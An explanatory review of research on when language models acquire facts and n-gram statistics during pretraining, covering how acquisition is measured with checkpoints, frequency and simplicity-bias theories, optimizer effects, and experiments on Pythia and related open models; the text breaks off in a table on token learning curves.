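# Predicting When Language Models Acquire Facts and Statistical Patterns During Pretraining

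## What it means for a model to acquire a fact, and how the moment is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict what comes next in a corpus, an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. If the finished model completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo", it learned to do so because this helped it predict the corpus slightly better, not because anyone entered the fact by hand.

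Language models learn common words and short phrases early in pretraining, many facts much later, and some facts never. If this process is regular enough, a developer could predict what a half-trained model has learned, or what a planned model will learn, and adjust the data or the length of the run accordingly. This matters because training runs are expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an openly released model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices.

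In this research, a model "acquires" a fact when it passes a stated test. The term does not imply belief or understanding. Researchers use different tests, and the choice of test can greatly change when a model appears to have acquired a fact.

### Steps, checkpoints and loss

The training program first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which often contains around 50,000 tokens. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 50% gives 0.7, and 100% gives 0. The program then calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss.

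Training processes many texts at a time. Each group of texts is a batch, and each update to the model's weights is a step. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained *Pythia*, a family of models for research, on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. They ran 143,000 steps, which comes to roughly 300 billion tokens. A twenty-token sentence that states a fact is about a hundred-thousandth of one such batch.

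The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it for the rest of the run. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), a set of small models for tracking facts, used a 1,000-step warm-up and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. A late step therefore tends to change the parameters less than an early one, so the number of steps is only a rough measure of how much training has happened.

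During pretraining, the training program saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. Researchers can later load a checkpoint and test it as if training had stopped there. Because they date acquisition from these tests, they can't place it more precisely than the interval between two checkpoints.

Developers usually measure training progress by held-out loss, the average loss on text kept out of training. This average falls smoothly, even when the loss on individual tokens does not. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained the same 124-million-parameter design five times, with different random starts and shuffled data. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly while the overall loss kept falling. For a typical token, the curve from one run lay closer to the same token's curve in another run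 than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Token-level curves therefore contain a repeatable pattern to forecast, which held-out loss alone doesn't show.

### Patterns, facts and wording

A statistical pattern is a regularity in which strings of text go together. For example, "States" often follows "United", and a program can detect this by counting n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens. A fact is about the world, and researchers usually write it as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Australia, capital, Canberra).

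Tests use only text, so in practice it is hard to distinguish a learned fact from a statistical pattern. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is also a fixed string, and a model could complete it by memorizing the string alone. Statistical patterns can also favor a wrong answer. A corpus that frequently mentions Australia and Sydney together can make a model more likely to answer "Sydney".

One remedy is to test the fact in words that the model has not seen. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon, and slipped them into training. For each passage they prepared fifteen test prompts, or probes:

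- five repeat a sentence from the passage exactly and stop before its last phrase;
- five paraphrase such a sentence and keep the same final phrase;
- five have an ending that follows only from combining several sentences of the passage.

A model that passes only the verbatim probes has memorised a sentence. Passing the paraphrased probes is better evidence that it has learned the fact, and passing the combined probes is better still. Results for "factual knowledge" that rest on verbatim wording therefore deserve some suspicion.

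The form of the prompt also matters. A model that has only been pretrained has not been trained specifically to answer questions, so Gottesman and colleagues rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence whose next words should be the answer.

### Ways of scoring an answer

The most sensitive score is the log-probability of the answer, which Chang, Park and colleagues used. It can show the effect of a single passage even when the answer is far from the model's top choice. But it can also rise without the model learning the fact. Once a model has learned that a city name should follow "The capital of Australia is", the log-probability of every city rises, including Canberra's.

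Subtracting the log-probability of a chosen wrong answer removes most of that effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) pairs each correct answer with one alternative and tracks the margin, which is the difference between their log-probabilities. The result depends on which alternative is chosen, and a model can prefer Canberra to Sydney while still putting most of its probability on something else.

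A stricter test is whether the answer ranks first among all tokens, though a first-ranked answer can still have a low probability. In *LensLapse*, a tool for browsing checkpoints, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) gave a 70-million-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At the last checkpoint, "Tokyo" ranked first with a probability of 8.2%.

Exact-match accuracy is the measure closest to how people use a model. The model writes out an answer, which either matches the correct one or doesn't, so researchers tend to report the share of correct answers over a set of facts. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 91 small tasks, one of which asks for the capitals of 184 countries. An accuracy of 50% on that task means the model got 92 capitals right, but readers can't tell from the score which capitals those were.

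Researchers also have to decide how many questions about a fact a model must answer correctly before the fact counts as learned. Gottesman and colleagues count a fact as learned if the model correctly answers at least one question that links the subject to the answer. This criterion is lenient, especially for facts with many questions, because each question gives the model another chance to pass.

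### One curve, several dates

This example uses an invented learning curve for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", with "Sydney" as the chosen wrong answer. We assume that each city name is a single token.

| Step | Probability of Canberra | Probability of Sydney | Margin (nats) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | −1.39 | the |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.61 | the |
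| 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.05 | +0.18 | the |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.69 | Canberra |
| 16,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.69 | Sydney |
| 32,000 | 0.24 | 0.12 | +0.69 | Canberra |
| 64,000 | 0.45 | 0.09 | +1.61 | Canberra |
| 128,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +1.39 | Canberra |

The margin is the natural logarithm of Canberra's probability divided by Sydney's. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the model acquires the fact at step 8,000 if acquisition means the first time the margin exceeds the threshold. If the margin must also stay above the threshold from then on, which is the kind of rule Picozzi uses, the same curve gives step 32,000, four times as late.

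The "first time above" rule can count a brief chance rise as acquisition. The result of the "from then on" rule depends on when the run stops. If this run had ended at step 8,000, the acquisition date would be step 8,000, but if it had ended at step 16,000, the fact would count as never acquired.

Changing the threshold matters just as much. At 1 nat, both rules give step 64,000. A definition based on relative progress can give a very different step. Chang, Tu and Bergen fit a smooth curve to the loss on each token and date acquisition to the point where the curve has come halfway from chance to its best value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, halfway on the Canberra curve is a probability of about 0.3%, which the model reaches near step 1,400, when "Sydney" still has at least four times the probability of "Canberra". The halfway rule suits ordinary running text, where there is no particular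 wrong answer to beat, but it counts facts as acquired far too early.

Real curves fluctuate like this. In the run that Okada and colleagues examined, "Tokyo" reached the top rank at step 8,000, lost it for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000, and then regained it. It ranked first at 10 of 38 checkpoints. "Oxygen", as the completion of "Water is made of hydrogen and", also ranked first at step 8,000 but no longer did by the end of training. These examples come from a few prompts on a very small model, so they show that such curves exist but not how common they are.

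How similar the order of learning looks across models depends partly on how acquisition is defined. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which pairs of models acquired their tasks, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.86 when they dated each task to the first checkpoint with at least 50% accuracy, and 0.79 when they required 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. It fell to about 0.5 when they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score. They suspect that a weak model reaches such a threshold early while still being bad at the task, which seems right.

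### Four kinds of forecast

"Predicting what a model knows" can mean at least four things. Suppose a developer has a list of 1,000 facts and a training run of 128,000 steps.

- How much: the model will have about 600 of the facts by step 64,000. This can be exactly right even if the developer would have picked the wrong 600.
- In what order: Canberra will come before the capital of Kyrgyzstan. This survives if the whole run turns out to be twice as slow as expected.
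- When: the model will acquire Canberra at around step 32,000. Errors here make most sense as ratios, and Picozzi accordingly measures time in doublings of the step count, so that an error of one unit means too early or too late by a factor of two.
- Still known later: a fact that the model has at step 8,000 will still be there at step 128,000. The Tokyo and oxygen curves are enough to show that this doesn't follow from the date of acquisition, because models can forget.

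Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. Forecasting the total is probably the easiest, since errors on individual facts can cancel out.

The information available to the forecaster also matters. Picozzi uses corpus counts to measure how strongly sequences of one, two and three tokens favour the right answer over the wrong one. These counts are available before training starts, but converting them into predicted acquisition times requires calibration on other facts, using trained models. Such a forecast could help a developer choose the data before paying for the run.

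A forecast made during the run can also use checkpoints, which should make it more accurate, but by then much of the money has been spent. Some results sound like forecasts of this kind but are not. Liu and colleagues, for example, predict a held-out task's accuracy at each step from the accuracy of other tasks at that same step, which fills in a missing curve without predicting later steps.

### Why open models carry the research

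A researcher needs checkpoints to determine when a model acquired a fact, and needs the training corpus and the order in which the model processed it to explain why the model acquired the fact then. Few developers release all of this. Biderman and colleagues surveyed well-known model families in 2023 and counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2 and GPT-3, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo.

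Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models: one at the start, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a public English corpus, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version of the corpus were given the same text in the same order. A tool rebuilds every batch, so anyone can check whether a given sentence had appeared in training by step 8,000.

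The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), allow experiments too. Ai2 released the optimizer states, the running averages that a training program carries from step to step. With these, Chang, Park and colleagues could restart training from a checkpoint, change part of a batch, and otherwise continue as Ai2 had. The newer Olmo 3 has base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint and the training tokens. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then on long documents. A fact may appear mainly in those later stages, and counts from the first stage alone would miss it.

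For LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and saved about 4,000 checkpoints. They also labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage, even where the text refers to them only indirectly, as in "the team", so they can trace each one to the training steps that mention it. The best model correctly answers only 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test made up largely of obscure facts, although Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model does little better at 8.7%.

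The newest suite is Olmicro, which has five models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a way to study modern models on modest hardware, in the tradition of Pythia. Ai2's *Olmicro* collection includes every intermediate checkpoint and the full training state.

Outsiders have almost none of this for the largest commercial models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data and computing power were among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the team rewrote many of its criteria, which may explain part of the fall. Companies that release downloadable models don't necessarily disclose more. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish the parameters of their flagship models,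 and they averaged 30.

An outsider can test a finished commercial model and estimate how much it knows. Without the corpus and the checkpoints, however, they can't count how often a fact came up, determine when the model learned it, or see whether the model once knew it and lost it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so a correct answer may come from the model having seen the test question in training. The companies presumably keep their checkpoints and data records, and could run all of these experiments themselves.

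## Why frequent and simple patterns should be learned first

Two theoretical arguments predict the order in which a model learns patterns, without using any checkpoints. The first is that networks should learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. The second is that they should learn common patterns before rare ones, because each exposure moves the model a little closer to learning a pattern. The two arguments usually predict the same order, because a short phrase such as "States" is at least as common as any longer phrase that contains it, such as "United States". The predictions differ for text such as a standard software licence, which is long and complicated but often repeated. A model should learn the licence late if simplicity sets the order and early if frequency does.

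### Simple statistics in image classifiers

The simplicity argument came from work on networks that classify images. Like language models, these networks learn through small updates that reduce the loss. The basic method is gradient descent, and its stochastic version, SGD, uses one batch of examples per step.

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort images into two classes, such as animals and objects. They measured how much of a network's success could be explained by a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels and checks whether it passes a threshold. Early in training, the linear classifier explained most of the network's success. On one task, when the network matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the share was 80%, compared with 31% for a random classifier of the same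 accuracy. The networks kept this linear part as they learned more complicated distinctions.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposes a simplicity bias that concerns the data rather than the network's function. Under this distributional simplicity bias, a network first uses simple statistics of its inputs, such as averages, and only later uses more complex ones. The paper's smallest example is a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The boundary first depends on the difference between the two class averages, then also on the covariances (how pairs of inputs vary together), and later on a fourth-order statistic as well. Because the boundary stays straight throughout, the neuron's function never gets more complex, even though it depends on increasingly complex statistics.

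They also trained a network on fake images that matched the real ones only in the averages and covariances of each class. For about the first 50 steps, this network did as well on real test images as a network trained on real images. With more realistic fake images, the two networks performed equally well for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

### The Taylor series argument

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, offer a reason to expect this order in general. Suppose the input is a single number x with average μ, and the network's loss on it is L(x). A Taylor series rewrites the loss using its derivatives at μ. Averaging over the data gives

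average loss = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2! × E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/3! × E[(x − μ)³] + …

where E means the average over the data. The first-derivative term drops out because deviations from the average cancel. The averages of powers are moments, and the second one is the variance. Real inputs have many coordinates, so the second-order terms also include the covariance of every pair, the third-order terms include every combination of three, and so on. Each moment describes the data, and the derivative in front of it measures how much that moment matters to the network's loss.

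At the start of training, the low-order terms should dominate. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, multiplying more of them together gives smaller numbers. Higher orders also have more combinations of inputs, which roughly cancels this effect when the inputs are independent. The factorials still shrink the high-order terms, dividing a fourth-order term by 24 and a tenth-order term by about 3.6 million. As long as the derivatives of an untrained network are not extreme, its loss hardly depends on high-order statistics.

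As training changes the derivatives, the high-order terms can grow. Belrose and colleagues suppose that they become important in order, second before third and third before fourth. They suggest that low-order terms account for far more of the initial loss, so gradient descent can reduce the loss more by fitting them. This is plausible but not proven, because the series describes the loss at one moment, not how it changes during training. The series doesn't rule out a network learning a fifth-order pattern before a third-order one if the fifth-order pattern is common enough to reduce the loss faster. The argument therefore needs evidence from real training runs, and Belrose and colleagues found some in Pythia checkpoints.

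### Why n-grams are moments

To apply this argument to language, we need moments of text. A one-hot encoding replaces each token with a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the token. With a vocabulary of just "New" and "York", "New" becomes (1, 0) and "York" becomes (0, 1), so the text "New York" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1).

Suppose a corpus has four two-token texts: "New York" twice, "York New" once and "New New" once. The average of the first coordinate is 3/4, the fraction of texts that start with "New". The product of the first and fourth coordinates is 1 for "New York" and 0 for the other texts, so its average is 2/4, the frequency of the bigram "New York".

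Belrose and colleagues prove that every moment of one-hot text is an n-gram frequency, and every n-gram frequency is a moment. The order of the moment is the number of tokens involved. Language models work with embeddings instead, which are learned lists of numbers that stand for tokens. Belrose and colleagues also prove that if two corpora have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings have the same moments up to that order.

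The theorem defines n-grams more broadly than usual, since the tokens don't have to be next to each other. "Australia" followed by "Canberra" ten tokens later is a second-order statistic, just like "United States". The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model to learn neighbouring pairs before distant ones.

Connecting "Australia" with "Sydney" involves two tokens, whereas the fact that Canberra is the capital involves at least three: "Australia", "capital" and "Canberra". If models learn pairs before larger combinations, a model could at first predict "Sydney" as the capital because it often appears with "Australia", and later learn to predict "Canberra". This stage would not occur if "Australia" appeared more often with "Canberra" than with "Sydney" in the corpus.

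### Learning in stages

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, describe a mechanism that does include time. A saddle point is a setting of the parameters where the loss is flat but falls further away in some direction. Training slows down near a saddle point, which produces a plateau in the loss, and then speeds up again. Zhang and colleagues show that a wide network near a saddle point can behave like a much narrower one, first as if it had one working unit, then two, then three. A unit may be a neuron or an attention head, which is a component that lets a language model use information from other tokens. In this theory, a solution is "simple" if it needs few units.

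In a linear network with very small starting weights, the weights for each association between inputs and outputs grow exponentially at a rate equal to its strength s in the training data, so learning it takes time proportional to 1/s. The network therefore learns associations one after another, strongest first. For example, if the weights start at 0.001 and one association is twice as strong as another, the weights for the weaker one are still at about 0.03 when those for the stronger one reach about 1. Since an association is strong partly because it is common, the simplicity and frequency arguments are hard to separate here.

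In a simplified attention network, the random starting weights also matter, because the head that starts largest grows much faster than the others. When Zhang and colleagues made all associations equally strong, the plateaus between stages disappeared in the linear network but not in the attention network. This limits forecasting, since a run's starting weights can't be predicted from corpus counts. The effect may be small for typical tokens, though, since the same token followed similar curves across Chang, Tu and Bergen's five runs despite different random starts.

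The theory of these dynamics covers two-layer networks, and its extension to deep language models is still a conjecture. Larger initial weights weaken the plateaus, and some kinds of network probably don't show these stages at all.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that models are biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, rather than towards simplicity itself. Models would then learn simple statistics first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes simple patterns common.

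*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex pattern is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to describe the pattern itself. For example, if a pattern takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 5 bits each time it occurs, the savings match the length of its description after 200 occurrences. A pattern that takes twice as many bits to describe needs twice as much data, and so does one that is half as common. The theory concerns the size of the training set rather than time within a run, but in pretraining the two mostly grow together.

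### A toy model of one fact

The frequency argument is easier to make precise. For a fact with two possible answers, Canberra and Sydney, let z be the natural logarithm of the odds of the right answer, the margin that Picozzi tracks. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the loss with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z), which is minus the probability of the wrong answer. Each example therefore produces a large update when the model favors the wrong answer and a small one when it is nearly certain of the right answer.

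If the fact makes up a share p of the training examples, and gradient descent adjusts z directly, then

dz/dt = p / (1 + e^z)

where t is training time in units that make the learning rate equal to 1. Moving the terms with z to one side and integrating gives

p·t = (z + e^z) − (z₀ + e^(z₀))

where z₀ is the starting value. At even odds, z₀ is 0. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so z is ln 9, or about 2.2. Getting there takes p·t = (2.2 + 9) − (0 + 1), or about 10.2.

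A real model chooses among far more than two tokens. If it starts with 50,000 equally likely answers and a separate score for each, almost the same equation holds for the odds of the right answer against all the others combined. The only important difference is that these odds start much lower.

| Probability of the right answer | p·t from even odds | p·t from 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11.8 |
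| 75% | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 22.0 |
| 99% | 102.6 | 114.4 |

Increasing the number of candidates from two to 50,000 only about doubles the time to reach 90%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the time much more, because training on a fact changes the model very little once it has the fact mostly right.

The time to any given threshold is proportional to 1/p. If two facts have shares of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and both start at 50%, the common fact reaches 90% at t = 10,200, when the rare one is only at 51%. The rare fact reaches 90% at t = 1,020,000. If one unit of t were one training step, the rare fact would be at about 65% after 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's training run.

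In this model, z depends only on p·t and the starting point. Facts with the same starting point therefore follow the same curve when z is plotted against p·t, and a fact that appears half as often takes exactly twice as long to learn. Researchers can test this prediction. Forecasters who know when one of these facts is learned can also use frequency alone to predict when the others will be.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for many facts stored together in one matrix. Under gradient descent, the loss on each fact eventually falls in proportion to 1/(p·t), as in the toy model.

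### From Zipf's law to the number of facts known

A few words are very common and most are rare. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the word at rank r is roughly proportional to r^(−a), with a close to 1. Suppose that the frequency p of facts follows the same kind of law. At time t, the model has learned every fact for which p·t is above some threshold, such as 10.2. Because p falls as r^(−a), the number of learned facts, which equals the rank of the rarest one, grows as t^(1/a).

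For example, doubling the training time multiplies the number of known facts by 2^0.8, or 1.74, when a = 1.25, but by only 1.41 when a = 2. A stricter test of knowledge lowers the count at every point but doesn't change the growth exponent. This may help explain why totals are easier to forecast than individual facts.

Heaps' law, a closely related rule from linguistics, describes how the number of different words in a text grows with its length. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives it from Zipf's law and gets the same exponent, 1/a. The paper illustrates it with an artificial source called a Santa Fe process, in which each token names a numbered yes-or-no fact and gives its answer, which never changes. A learner can only guess the answer the first time a fact comes up, but can predict it perfectly after that. It needs one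 exposure per fact instead of many, yet the number of facts it knows still grows as t^(1/a).

Real text fits the formula less well. Dębowski notes that simple estimates for novel-sized texts often give an exponent a of about 1 but vocabulary growth of about t^0.8, whereas the formula gives growth proportional to t when a = 1. Facts may also have a different exponent from words, so a developer would have to measure the exponent for facts.

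The loss falls much more slowly than the number of learned facts grows. The facts that the model hasn't learned yet make up a share of the data that shrinks as t^(−(1 − 1/a)). With a = 1.25, doubling the length of the run adds 74% more facts but reduces this part of the loss by only 13%, because the newly learned facts rarely come up.

Eric Michaud and colleagues reached the same exponent in 2023. They proposed that a model's abilities consist of many discrete skills, which it learns in order of how often they help with prediction. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many that the total loss falls smoothly.

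The toy model predicts the same order as they do, but not always the same suddenness. A fact that starts at even odds needs about 11 times as much training to reach 90% probability as to reach 60%, so the change is gradual. If it starts at 1 in 50,000, its probability stays below 1% until p·t is about 6 and reaches 90% by 22, which looks much more like acquiring a discrete skill. Their skills can also be much broader than facts, and it's not obvious how to count how often a model uses one.

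The measured exponents fit the theory less well. Dębowski calculates that vocabulary growth of t^0.8 implies a loss that falls as t^(−0.2), but an influential early study of language models found about t^(−0.095). Later studies report widely different exponents. Dębowski doubts that derivations of this kind can fully explain the differences, so a developer can't rely on theory for the exponent.

### What the toy model leaves out

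In the toy model z can only rise, so the model never forgets. In a real run, the updates between two exposures may undo part of what the model learned. A crude correction is to let z also shrink at a rate λz:

dz/dt = p / (1 + e^z) − λz

A fact now needs p to be at least about 22λ to stay at 90%. A rarer fact levels off below 90%, however long the run. With λ = 1/10,000, the cutoff for p is about 1 in 450. Forgetting could therefore explain why models never learn some facts, which the original equation can't explain. The decay term is invented, though, and real forgetting may follow a different curve.

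The toy model also treats every fact as separate, but real facts share structure. Each sentence about a capital helps a language model learn that "The capital of Australia is" should be followed by a city, so a rare fact can benefit from all the common ones of the same kind. These facts can also share a long delay before any of them are learned, which the toy model leaves out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, reports that models learn facts only after an extended plateau, whose shape depends on how frequencies vary across the people and things in the data.

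Li and colleagues also leave out limits on capacity. They assume at least as many embedding dimensions as facts and give each fact its own direction, so facts never compete for space. A small model trained on billions of facts can't give each one its own direction. If it can store only some facts, it should presumably keep the common ones, and the number of facts learned would then no longer grow as t^(1/a).

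The final assumption, that an exposure's effect depends on how well the model already knows the fact but not on when the exposure comes, is also doubtful. Biderman et al. (2026) cite evidence that models memorize text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though the models have more unused capacity before that.

### How the optimizer changes the result

The 1/p rule assumes that the optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into parameter updates, is plain gradient descent. Developers rarely train large language models this way. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, and some developers have recently adopted Muon.

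Under gradient descent, a fact that is a hundred times as common produces an update a hundred times as large. Muon removes most of this difference by splitting the update to each parameter matrix into independent directions and making them all equally strong. Li and colleagues analyze a simplified version of Muon and find that when the training answers contain no errors, the loss on every fact falls at nearly the same exponential rate, whatever its frequency, so the 1/p rule no longer holds.

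Adding errors to the training answers makes the problem more realistic. If frequencies follow a power law with a = 1.25, the excess loss under gradient descent falls no faster than about T^(−0.2), where T is the length of the run. Under Muon it falls at least as fast as T^(−2), up to logarithmic factors.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, find that simplified Muon learns all associations in a linear network at the same speed. It finishes the weakest ones first because they need to grow the least, which is the reverse of the order under gradient descent.

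The effect of AdamW is harder to predict. Li and colleagues study a simplified version that keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient. This version would even out the effect of frequency, as Muon does, if each parameter corresponded to one fact, but in real networks parameters don't. In their simulation of 100 facts, AdamW learned unevenly, and the gap between the best- and worst-known facts fluctuated without a clear pattern. So theory gives little reason to expect an exact 1/p relationship in models trained with AdamW.

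I doubt that Muon makes frequency irrelevant in real pretraining. The theory assumes that every step uses the whole set of facts, so even the rarest fact contributes a small gradient that Muon can enlarge. In real pretraining, each step uses one batch, and a fact missing from that batch contributes nothing for Muon to enlarge. The number of exposures should therefore still matter a lot for facts that appear in only a small fraction of batches.

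Equal treatment may also hurt generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small networks to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but showed them only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with gradient descent learned the shared rule and handled the missing combinations correctly, while those trained with simplified Muon learned the 14 perfectly but failed on the rest. If language models behave similarly, a model trained with Muon could learn one wording of a rare fact sooner but take longer to connect it with other wordings.

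This matters for forecasting because DeepSeek used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, while much of the evidence from open checkpoints comes from older models. A forecast calibrated on those older models could predict that a model trained with Muon will learn rare facts later than it actually does.

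## Statistical patterns in released checkpoints: from single-word counts to longer contexts

If language models learn simple statistics first, a model early in training should predict much like a table of word counts, and a slightly later one like a table of word-pair counts. Researchers can test this with released checkpoints, usually by comparing them with n-gram models, which predict each token from counts in the corpus. A unigram model uses only overall frequencies, a bigram model also uses the previous token, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four.

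### Grafting and deleting statistics

Belrose and colleagues proposed two criteria for deciding whether a network relies only on statistics up to a certain order. If researchers edit examples of one class so that their low-order statistics match those of another, the network should assign the examples to the second class. If they remove all the higher-order information, the network should perform no worse.

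They tested both methods on image classifiers. For grafting, they shifted the pixel statistics of one class to match another while changing each image as little as possible. A photo of a Pekinese dog given the pixel statistics of goldfish images still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. Early in training, the networks often classified the edited images by their grafted statistics. On a ten-class task, where random guessing would give 10%, one network design assigned over 40% of the edited images to the grafted class at around step 1,000.

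For the deletion test, they generated fake images that matched a class's averages, or both its averages and covariances, but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier on the fakes that matched only the averages, and peaked higher on those that also matched the covariances. Later in training, accuracy fell on both kinds, often below chance, as the networks came to depend on details the fakes lacked.

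### Pythia on n-gram text

For language, Belrose and colleagues used only the deleting test. They counted tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and sampled artificial text from the counts. In the text sampled from pair counts (bigram text), each pair is about as common as in the Pile, but the text as a whole is meaningless. They then measured the loss on the artificial text at each checkpoint of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

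The loss on both kinds of text fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of the run, and the unigram text reached its low point first. The loss then rose until about step 1,000 before falling again. Because Pythia's early checkpoints are at doubling intervals, the timing of the low point is only accurate to about a factor of two.

The rise is the most informative part because it suggests that the models had relied on simple counts and were starting to use longer contexts. A model that is learning to use longer contexts bases its predictions partly on earlier tokens, which are misleading in bigram text because each token there is chosen using only the one before it.

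Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall in loss to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text being read. A model with this ability should do better towards the end of a long sample than near the start. The 12-billion-parameter model showed some of this improvement on unigram text by step 1,000, but showed it on bigram text only after step 8,000. The loss on bigram text had started to fall well before then, so in-context learning may not explain all of that fall.

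In these models, random seeds made very little difference to the pattern, and a much longer learning-rate warm-up didn't consistently change the shape of the curves. In the smaller models, the loss on the artificial text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models have too little capacity to keep the early n-gram statistics alongside what they learn later.

The evidence is weaker for longer sequences. On text sampled from 3-gram and 4-gram counts, the loss never clearly rose, although on 3-gram text it levelled off around when the unigram and bigram losses were rising. A loss that only falls could simply reflect general improvement, so this test doesn't show that Pythia goes through a separate trigram stage.

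The artificial text also reproduces only sequences of neighbouring tokens, although the theorem about n-grams and moments covers tokens at any distance. Belrose and colleagues left out combinations of non-adjacent tokens, called skip-grams, because counting them would have taken far more memory and storage.

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) partly fills this gap. A transformer is the kind of network behind Pythia and most other language models. The researchers trained a simplified transformer, instead of counting, and used its depth to limit how many tokens can interact in one prediction. One layer captures only pairs of tokens, two layers capture groups of up to three, and three layers capture groups of up to five. The tokens can be anywhere in the passage. Text sampled from such a model approximates the original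 corpus with the more complex interactions removed.

They then trained an ordinary transformer on real Wikipedia articles and tested it on these copies. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its loss was nearly the same on all of them. The model stopped improving on the low-order copies after about 60 passes but kept improving on the high-order one. This supports the predicted order without assuming that the tokens are neighbours. But the model was small, and it filled in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Rende and colleagues also tested models that predict the next token, but training over dozens of passes differs greatly from a pretraining run that uses most of its text once.

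### Learning curves of single tokens

An average loss can't show when a model learns to predict a particular word in a particular sentence. Chang, Tu and Bergen sampled a million tokens in context from text they had kept out of training and followed them through their five training runs, using 222 checkpoints per run.

The text the models generated at each stage suggests that they learned single-word counts before patterns that depend on longer contexts. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences, though still with some repetition.

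The models' predictions followed the same progression. Their correlation with unigram predictions was highest at around step 1,000, and the correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions peaked later, in that order. This extends the sequence beyond the two stages that are clear in Pythia. The correlations show that the predictions are similar, but not that the models store n-gram counts.

Chang and colleagues then asked which features of the text predict a token's learning curve. Under their halfway rule, a token counted as acquired when its loss had fallen halfway from chance to its best value. They measured forgetting by adding up all the rises in the smoothed loss curve.

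| Information used | Variance explained in acquisition date | Variance explained in forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | 76.3% | 8.3% |
| Token frequency and 5-gram probability | 76.4% | 23.2% |
| All six features | 78.1% | 27.2% |

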